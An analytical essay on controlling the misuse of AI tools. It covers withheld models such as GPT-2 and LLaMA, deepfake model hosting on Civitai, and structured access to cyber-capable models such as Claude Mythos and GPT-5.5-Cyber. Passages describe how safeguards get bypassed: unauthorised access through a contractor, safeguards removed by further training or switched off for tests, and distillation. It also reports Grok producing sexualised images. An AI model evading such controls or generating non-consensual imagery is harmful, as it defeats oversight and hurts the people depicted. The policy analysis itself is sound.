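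Existing laws have done more to limit Clearview than other companies' restraint. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under a 2008 Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million the same year. Clearview was still fighting that case in October 2026, arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also said an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview has an interest in exaggerating the danger, but if it is right, a regulator could shut down a supplier that has survived years of bad publicity.

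## Withholding code and model files to prevent misuse

Clearview did not need Google's face search software because it could build its own. Similarly, a developer that keeps its code and model weights private prevents misuse only by people who cannot rebuild the tool, have no equivalent and do not get a copy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would misuse a tool if its developer published it. Of these, 80% cannot rebuild it, which leaves 800. Half of the 800 have no equivalent, which leaves 400. Of the 400, 90% never obtain a leaked or stolen copy, which leaves 360. Withholding the tool therefore stops 36% of would-be misusers:

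0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Situation | Cannot rebuild it | Have no equivalent | Obtain no copy | Misusers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| The developer prevents every leak | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| The files leak widely | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Someone else publishes a similar tool | 80% | 5% | 90% | 3.6% |

Because the shares are multiplied together, one low share eliminates most of the benefit of withholding. If half of the people who want the tool can use something similar, perfect security adds only four percentage points to that benefit.

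Stopping 36% of misusers may prevent less than 36% of the harm from hacking, because the people who can rebuild a tool are the most skilled and may do most of the damage. But someone with no technical skill can badly hurt a classmate or colleague with fake nude images. Withholding should therefore work better against abuse by many unskilled people than against attacks by a few experts.

### GPT-2

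In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released only a small version of the model. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time to discuss the risks. It then released larger versions in stages.

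| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

Others rebuilt the full model before OpenAI released it. In June, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's researchers and others. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs. They had adapted another group's public code and estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing. Leahy's restraint delayed an open copy by about two months at most, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. OpenAI withheld its own model for almost eleven more weeks, while anyone could download a close equivalent.

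OpenAI released the full model in November, along with its findings on misuse. It had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

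The lack of visible misuse may mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was too weak to help propagandists who could write the text themselves, or that misuse went unnoticed. The small difference in credibility between text from the two largest versions suggests that holding back the largest achieved little in any case.

Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Journalists had received the news in advance, and headlines described a text generator too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to check its results. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton mocked the coverage in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). OpenAI's defenders replied that the field needed to practice handling dangerous releases before the risks grew. The delay attracted attention,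 but it also prompted outside research on misuse that probably would not have followed an immediate release. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell and researchers could work with the smaller versions.

Later models soon made GPT-2 obsolete. OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, in 2020 and offered it only through an API. By June 2021 anyone could download EleutherAI's GPT-J, which was four times the size of GPT-2. Fake news sites of the kind OpenAI had feared also appeared. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, identified 49 sites that seemed to consist mostly of AI-written articles. Some had accidentally published a chatbot's error messages, so their owners had probably misused a developer's hosted service, which keeping model weights private does not prevent.

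### DeepNude

In June 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, an anonymous programmer began selling DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nude images. The technology site Motherboard covered the app on June 26. The creator withdrew it the next day, saying that people were too likely to misuse it and that "the world is not yet ready for DeepNude".

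The withdrawal ended official sales, but the creator could not retrieve copies that customers had already downloaded, and he admitted that some would circulate. People soon posted versions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Motherboard, the app's makers then published its core code themselves, arguing that hiding it was pointless because others had already figured out how it worked. GitHub removed several copies in July for breaking its rules on sexual content.

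The software kept spreading. In *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), Sensity, a company that tracks fake media, described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that appeared to run an open-source version of DeepNude. By the end of July 2020, its users had publicly shared fake nude images of at least 104,852 women. About 70% of the targets were private individuals. Users only had to send the bot a photograph, so it reached people who could not have installed the original code.

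DeepNude's creator reacted to criticism faster than most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied, but only after he had released the app. If he had never released it, someone else might have written a similar one, since the underlying research was public. But the bot's operators used his code, or a version of it, so withholding it would at least have made them do more work.

### Downloadable models of real people

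By the mid-2020s, people who wanted fake images of a particular woman could often download a model that generates her likeness. Most such models are *adapters*, small files that modify a larger image generator, usually an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion.

The main source was Civitai, an American site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. The Oxford Internet Institute researchers also labelled by hand some 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% imitated women. Some of the women were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

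The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims or images, because one person may download many models and a single model can produce any number of pictures. Not every picture is sexual, either. Uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and far fewer with explicit terms. These tags may understate sexual use, because uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models of them, so an uploader could comply by choosing harmless example pictures.

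Civitai also let users pay one another to make models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found that 323, or under 7%, were for images of real people. But Civitai had 12–13 million visitors a month by late 2024, and most of them could download existing models without paying anyone.

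### Civitai's ban

Civitai changed its rules in spring 2025 under pressure from its card payment processors. In April it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes were not enough to keep card payments, and in May the site announced that it would lose them from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit*.

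On May 22 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether sexual or not. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks.

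The ban was therefore partly in anticipation of the Act, but the payment companies probably mattered more. The Act covers images, not the models that produce them, and it gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, while Civitai had to satisfy its prospective payment partners that week. The simplified condition for holding back is *q* × *L* × *V* > *g*, where *L* is the share of future profit at risk. The payment companies had raised *L* close to 1 and could do so without persuading any users to leave.

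Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to University of Zurich research cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save the models before they were deleted, and by July 2025 had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasted Hugging Face's hosting of the models with an article in which its executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice".

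If Civitai deleted 50,000 models and 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, roughly nine in ten were not there. Some of these were surely on other sites or users' own computers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 adapters of real people on Civitai before the ban, and points out that the ban could not remove files people had already downloaded.

### Hosts, app stores and payment companies

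The developer of a published model cannot control copies on other people's computers. A *host*, the site that stores the file, can delete it so that no one else can download it there. It can also compare the *hash* of each new upload, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the hashes of files it has removed, and block any match. Hosts can act on a large scale if they choose to. Hawkins and colleagues report, for example, that Civitai told the child-safety organisation Thorn it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making sexual images of children.

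Many of the copies are also stored in relatively few accounts. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models that their creators advertised for uses that major hosts restrict, such as pornography, violence and the copying of protected characters. One archive site keeps many such models available after other hosts delete them, but it relies on Hugging Face for much of its storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 424 Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face could remove thousands of files at once by acting against those accounts, though the account owners might move to another host.

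An app store can keep a harmful app off most iPhones, and off many Android phones, without finding every copy of the underlying model. This matters most for people who would never install a model themselves. But the stores have to look for these apps and be willing to give up their share of the revenue. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that found more than 100 apps for making fake nude images in Apple's and Google's stores.

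Payment companies can threaten a site's whole income, wherever it keeps its files. They also serve many competing sites, so a competitor cannot simply take over the banned business and charge for it by card. Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A free archive run by volunteers is much less vulnerable to this pressure.

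Payment companies' power over these sites also harms people who did nothing wrong. Civitai's ban covered fan art of film characters and models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire, and Tensor.Art restricted pornography whether or not it showed a real person. Payment companies act to limit their own legal and reputational risks, and neither the sites' users nor the women in the images have any say in what the companies prohibit.

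### What happened after the removals

To know whether removals reduce misuse, researchers would need to count the fake images people made before and after them. Nobody can do this for models that run on private computers, so studies measure uploads, discussions and posts instead.

Civitai first tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day a large number of restricted models from Civitai appeared on the archive site. This looks more like copying than the migration Wang and colleagues describe, because the number of new restricted models on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. In May 2026 the archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, about 12% of the restricted models the researchers found there. Only 935 of the models in the whole study imitated real people, so these figures are a better measure of the market in restricted models than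 of sexual abuse.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 41 days of posts from a section of the anonymous message board 4chan where people request and exchange fake sexual images. Almost all of the models for generating sexual images that users linked to were on a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of those models at least once, but a determined user could still get them from the archive.

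Discussion on 4chan also suggests that users looked elsewhere after the ban. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from a different section and found that mentions of models, adapters and file-sharing services rose briefly in July and August 2025. Their data begin on June 9, after Civitai's ban, so they do not show how common such posts were before it. The ban inconvenienced some people. In July one user complained that they could not find models of two celebrities and said users now had to make their own.

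In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a better comparison to study the combined effect of two events. One was the passage of the Take It Down Act, and the other was the closure of MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake pornography, in May 2025 after it lost a key service provider. On three other forums, they compared sections for fake pornography with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other pornographic sections chosen to follow the same trend before the events. If the two then diverge, the events are a likely cause. The results suggest that such measures may change where and when people make and share the images without making them less common. But the study followed activity on the remaining forums, where displaced users were likely to go, and could not observe people who stopped making or sharing the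 images.

There is better evidence that money affects how much users promote an app. Medeiros and colleagues tracked mentions of commercial "nudify" apps on Reddit, where users earned credits by recruiting others. In October 2025, the most-mentioned app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Some users moved to other apps, and fewer mentions do not necessarily mean fewer images.

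Many people who want such images still cannot make them. Medeiros and colleagues identified 17,702 requests on 4chan for someone to produce an image, and found replies fulfilling only 62 of them. Their software misses some replies, so the true number is higher, but the gap is large. Removals can affect people who cannot make the images most, though these people can learn how. Of 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had earlier exchanged posts with people who shared instructions or tools.

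The targets may also be changing. In Cui and colleagues' data, 56% of the fake images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from the choice of site, because MrDeepfakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, while this part of 4chan has no such limit. Still, deleting models of famous women does little to protect a private person, because an acquaintance can make fake images of her with a photograph and a general image generator.

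### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the model weights only to academics, government bodies and other researchers who applied. On March 3, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked sites to remove copies, but it could not stop people from passing the weights directly to one another.

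A file becomes harder to protect as more people receive it. Suppose each of 1,000 approved researchers has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checking applicants more carefully lowers the individual risk, but it takes only one mistake for the file to leak. Under structured access, users never receive the weights, so a careless or dishonest one has no copy to leak.

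Within weeks of the leak, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford University adapted one to follow instructions for less than $600. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta in a letter that the leak could enable spam, fraud and harassment. Nobody has traced a major harm to the leak, though that would be hard to do. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that banned certain uses.

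A licence is a weak substitute for keeping control of a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Meta can sue a user who breaks the terms only if it finds out and a court has jurisdiction over that user.

### The case for open release

People who favour open release can accept that misuse happens. They argue that withholding code and model files often prevents little misuse and is a definite loss for everyone else.

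Withholding a model's weights limits scrutiny, because independent researchers who have them can examine how the model works internally, test it without permission and publish what they find. METR had to leave much of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic because the company wanted to keep it confidential, and nobody has that power over a study of an open-weight model. Research on a downloaded model is also easier to repeat because the model stays the same, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time, as users of GPT-4o discovered. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

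Another argument against withholding models is that it concentrates power. When a few companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else may ask and at what price, and governments can control the models through those companies. In June 2026 a single order to Anthropic took Fable 5 away from users worldwide, which could not have happened with a model already on their own machines. People who fear the abuse of concentrated power more than misuse by individuals will see it as a protection that released models cannot be recalled.

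Openness also helps people who cannot afford to train a large model. Özcan and colleagues note that GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 public generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and that the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America rose sharply. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of what the most capable open models add to the economy.

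Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned these arguments into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that critics of open release should show its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first describes the threat, how much of it already exists and how well current defences work. The analyst then shows what risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

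The test changes how serious some dangers look. For example, a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can a person, and spam filters and browser warnings work the same way whoever wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left out at least one step. Many showed that an open model could do something harmful but did not test whether an ordinary web search would have been just as useful.

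Fake sexual images make openness much harder to defend. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open image models add to this problem, and later measurements support them. Cui and colleagues ran detection software on fakes from 4chan and attributed about 42% of fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of videos to Wan, another open-weight model. Closed systems are not automatically safer. Grok, a hosted chatbot, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, although its owner could at least restrict it afterwards.

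The marginal-risk test can miss risk that builds up over several releases, because it compares each new model with what is already available. If each of ten successive open models makes a dangerous task 10% easier than the one before, each might pass the test, yet together they make the task about 2.6 times as easy (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, but it then has to explain why it should withhold what people can already download.

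Özcan and colleagues object that the test may demand evidence too late. They argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open-weight models are safe, because the models' abilities are growing quickly and a developer cannot reverse a release. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further. A defender of openness can reply that this reasoning would justify withholding almost any new model. The disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof, and placing it on the developer is more reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic than when it is a fraudulent email.

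OpenAI accepted some of that burden with the open-weight model that Altman had delayed in July 2025. Before releasing it as gpt-oss that August, the company trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the altered model was less capable in these areas than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This was a marginal-risk test that also allowed for the removal of safeguards, though OpenAI designed it and judged the results itself.

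Özcan and colleagues want developers across the industry to use a similar system of *tiered release*, sharing more of a model as they produce stronger evidence that it is safe. At present, one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one after hardly any testing.

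## Giving a powerful model only to approved users

A developer that thinks a model too dangerous to publish can still let some people use it. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's machines and users send it requests. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this gives a developer much finer control than publishing part of a system, because the developer can allow some uses and block others. Someone who receives part of a tool's code either lacks the knowledge to use it or can use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried that their chatbot DialoGPT wrote offensive text published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it write. Once users found a replacement for that code online, they could use the model without restriction.

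### What each control prevents and costs

Structured access depends above all on the developer keeping the weights, since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards or pass the model on. This is why Shevlane doesn't count OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as structured access. A rival without the weights can still try *distillation*, which means training another model on the first one's answers, but the developer can limit how many requests each user sends. Legitimate users lose the privacy and scope for research that open weights offer. Shevlane suggests that developers could restore some of this, for example by running outside researchers' tests on the model and sending back only the results.

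The developer also *vets* users, checking who they are and what they want to do. Vetting keeps out people who have no good reason to use a dangerous function and lets the developer relax safeguards for people who do. But legitimate users have to apply and wait, and they may be refused. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but a student who looks for software flaws in her spare time may struggle to prove that her work is legitimate.

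Vetting can fail because applicants can lie and thieves can steal approved accounts, so the developer also *monitors* what users do. OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into those it generally considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case, and it could enforce these rules because it saw the requests. Developers also use automatic filters, but these are imprecise in cybersecurity because someone trying to repair a flaw may send the same request as someone trying to attack it. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker also interrupts the defender. Monitoring also reduces every user's privacy.

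If monitoring reveals misuse, the developer can *revoke* a user's access or remove a function for everyone. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on December 8, 2026, Anthropic announced it would no longer let any customer use Claude for research into breaking encryption. Revoking access stops further misuse but doesn't undo harm already done. The power to revoke access also makes honest customers dependent on the developer and its government, as the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

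### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected this ability to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use it safely, and thought the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The same ability can also help people who maintain software find flaws, so the company wanted defenders to have it before attackers did, while it developed safeguards good enough for a wider release.

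Eleven organisations joined the project at launch: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Participants were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in *open-source software*, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

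Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 for every million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. It also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, whose maintainers are often volunteers and would have to deal with many of the flaws.

Anthropic widened access in stages. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that on June 2 Anthropic added organisations in 15 countries, including power, healthcare and communications companies, bringing the total to about 200. A week later it released Mythos 5, a separate and modestly stronger model, to a small group of partners. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that in August the company opened Mythos 5's security functions to more defenders, partly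 through other companies' products. It also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Since October 6, about six months after the project began with selected partners, any qualified security team has been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The original Glasswing members have moved into one of these levels. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's price.

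### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tools had missed. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was 16 years old, and testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

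On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model to check an earlier version. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws its partners had fixed. It said publishing details before users had installed the fixes would put those users at risk.

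More is known about open-source software because Anthropic keeps a public count. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
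| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the backlog grew because Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month between the two dates while maintainers repaired about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four more years to repair the 4,458 flaws that remained in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. These figures cover flaws of every severity and include flaws found by other Claude models. Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by May, or 14%.

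Anthropic offered several explanations in May. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count of fixes was probably too low. But Anthropic also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November the 90 days had passed for everything it had reported in spring, so the first explanation was much weaker.

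Human checking was also slow. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. They confirmed 6,009 of these (94%) as real, which is good evidence that false alarms were rare. But Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws on to maintainers, partly because some were already known and partly because it lacked the capacity to write all the reports. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, and some of these may be mistaken.

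The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and thought it "a big problem" that Anthropic released so few details. Anthropic has since published the details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. For the others, it publishes only a hash of each flaw's description, which lets anyone check later that the description was not changed. Until the full description is published, outsiders cannot judge how important the flaw is.

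Companies that repair their own code can work much faster than volunteers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a new security tool, its customers repaired over 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. This suggests that many defenders lacked time and staff more than access to the most powerful model. A longer lead over attackers would have helped these defenders more if someone had also paid for more maintainers.

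### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

According to an April Bloomberg report, a small group of unapproved users apparently gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

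If Bloomberg's account is right, vetting and monitoring both failed for about two weeks. But the group had only used the service and had not copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta could not cut off people who already had copies.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber

In April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI put GPT-5.5, a model of similar strength to Anthropic's, on general sale with safeguards against misuse. On May 7, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a version that refuses far fewer requests, available only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks. According to The Decoder, they could use it to analyse malicious software and to test their own defences by attacking them.

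OpenAI separates the dangerous function from the rest of the model. A programmer with no interest in hacking could use GPT-5.5 for ordinary work but could not use Mythos Preview. OpenAI's approach restricts legitimate users less, but it relies on the safeguards in the public version. If someone gets past them, vetting the users of GPT-5.5-Cyber does little to prevent misuse.

Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement sooner than its statements had suggested. When it expanded Project Glasswing on June 2, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it put Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, on general sale. The safeguards may have passed their final tests that week, or Anthropic may have accepted less certainty than it had asked for. Competition from GPT-5.5 gave it a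 reason not to wait. In autumn, Google also gave security testers access to Gemini 4 Argon before the public.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Giving defenders a model first is useful only if attackers have to wait. The *lead time* is the time between a restricted release and the arrival of an unrestricted system that can do the same. GPT-5.5 made Mythos Preview's lead less secure but did not end it, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who rated GPT-5.5-Cyber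 about equal to Mythos Preview.

Sceptics took the similar scores as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on general sale and no catastrophe had followed. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined this claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

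Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), which would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the tests that had shown the two models as equal were too easy to separate them, and others had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

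The seven months measure how far ahead of the trend the model arrived, not how long rivals will take to match it, since a rival can fall behind the trend or jump ahead of it. The trend is also based mainly on closed models. Most of the tests measure skill at developing exploits for known flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws.

The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined their code. It found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's advantage may be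 mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That still saves time for maintainers, who had too little of it.

Anthropic gained publicity by calling its model too dangerous to release. But Epoch AI's results show that the model's skill with exploits, at least, was a good reason to be more careful with it than with earlier models.

### How soon open-weight models caught up

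For an attacker, an open-weight model is the most convenient substitute, because nobody can monitor its use or take it away. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

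On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI trusted the short tasks more because it had many of them and only a few networks. Low prices also made the open models attractive. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model it matched.

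AISI warned that the July result did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had just made an unusually large jump. Another test that month, in which AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a newer model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, suggested they might take longer. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 tasks that required taking full control of a program, while the strongest models completed 20 on average, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step network attack. Leading American models averaged 28.5, TechInformed reported.

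The Decoder suggested that structured access might explain part of this gap. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude, the model would have picked up few of Claude's hacking skills, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. The test results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not show that Moonshot trained its model this way. If the hypothesis is right, restricting a model both keeps attackers from using it and slows the development of substitutes.

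The gap in network attacks closed in the autumn. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. It showed some restraint of its own, saying it had cut hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model nevertheless matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

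| Simulated network | Full attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Full attacks by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protection | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version of the same network | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to do anything similar for that model. The results therefore compare what the models can do, but an attacker who wanted to use Mythos 5 would also have had to get past Anthropic's vetting and monitoring.

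Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, an attacker who succeeds in three of ten attempts would spend about $140 per success, which is still very little for a criminal.

The samples are so small that AISI could easily have missed a real difference between the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks also had no staff or automatic systems defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI cautioned that success on these networks does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

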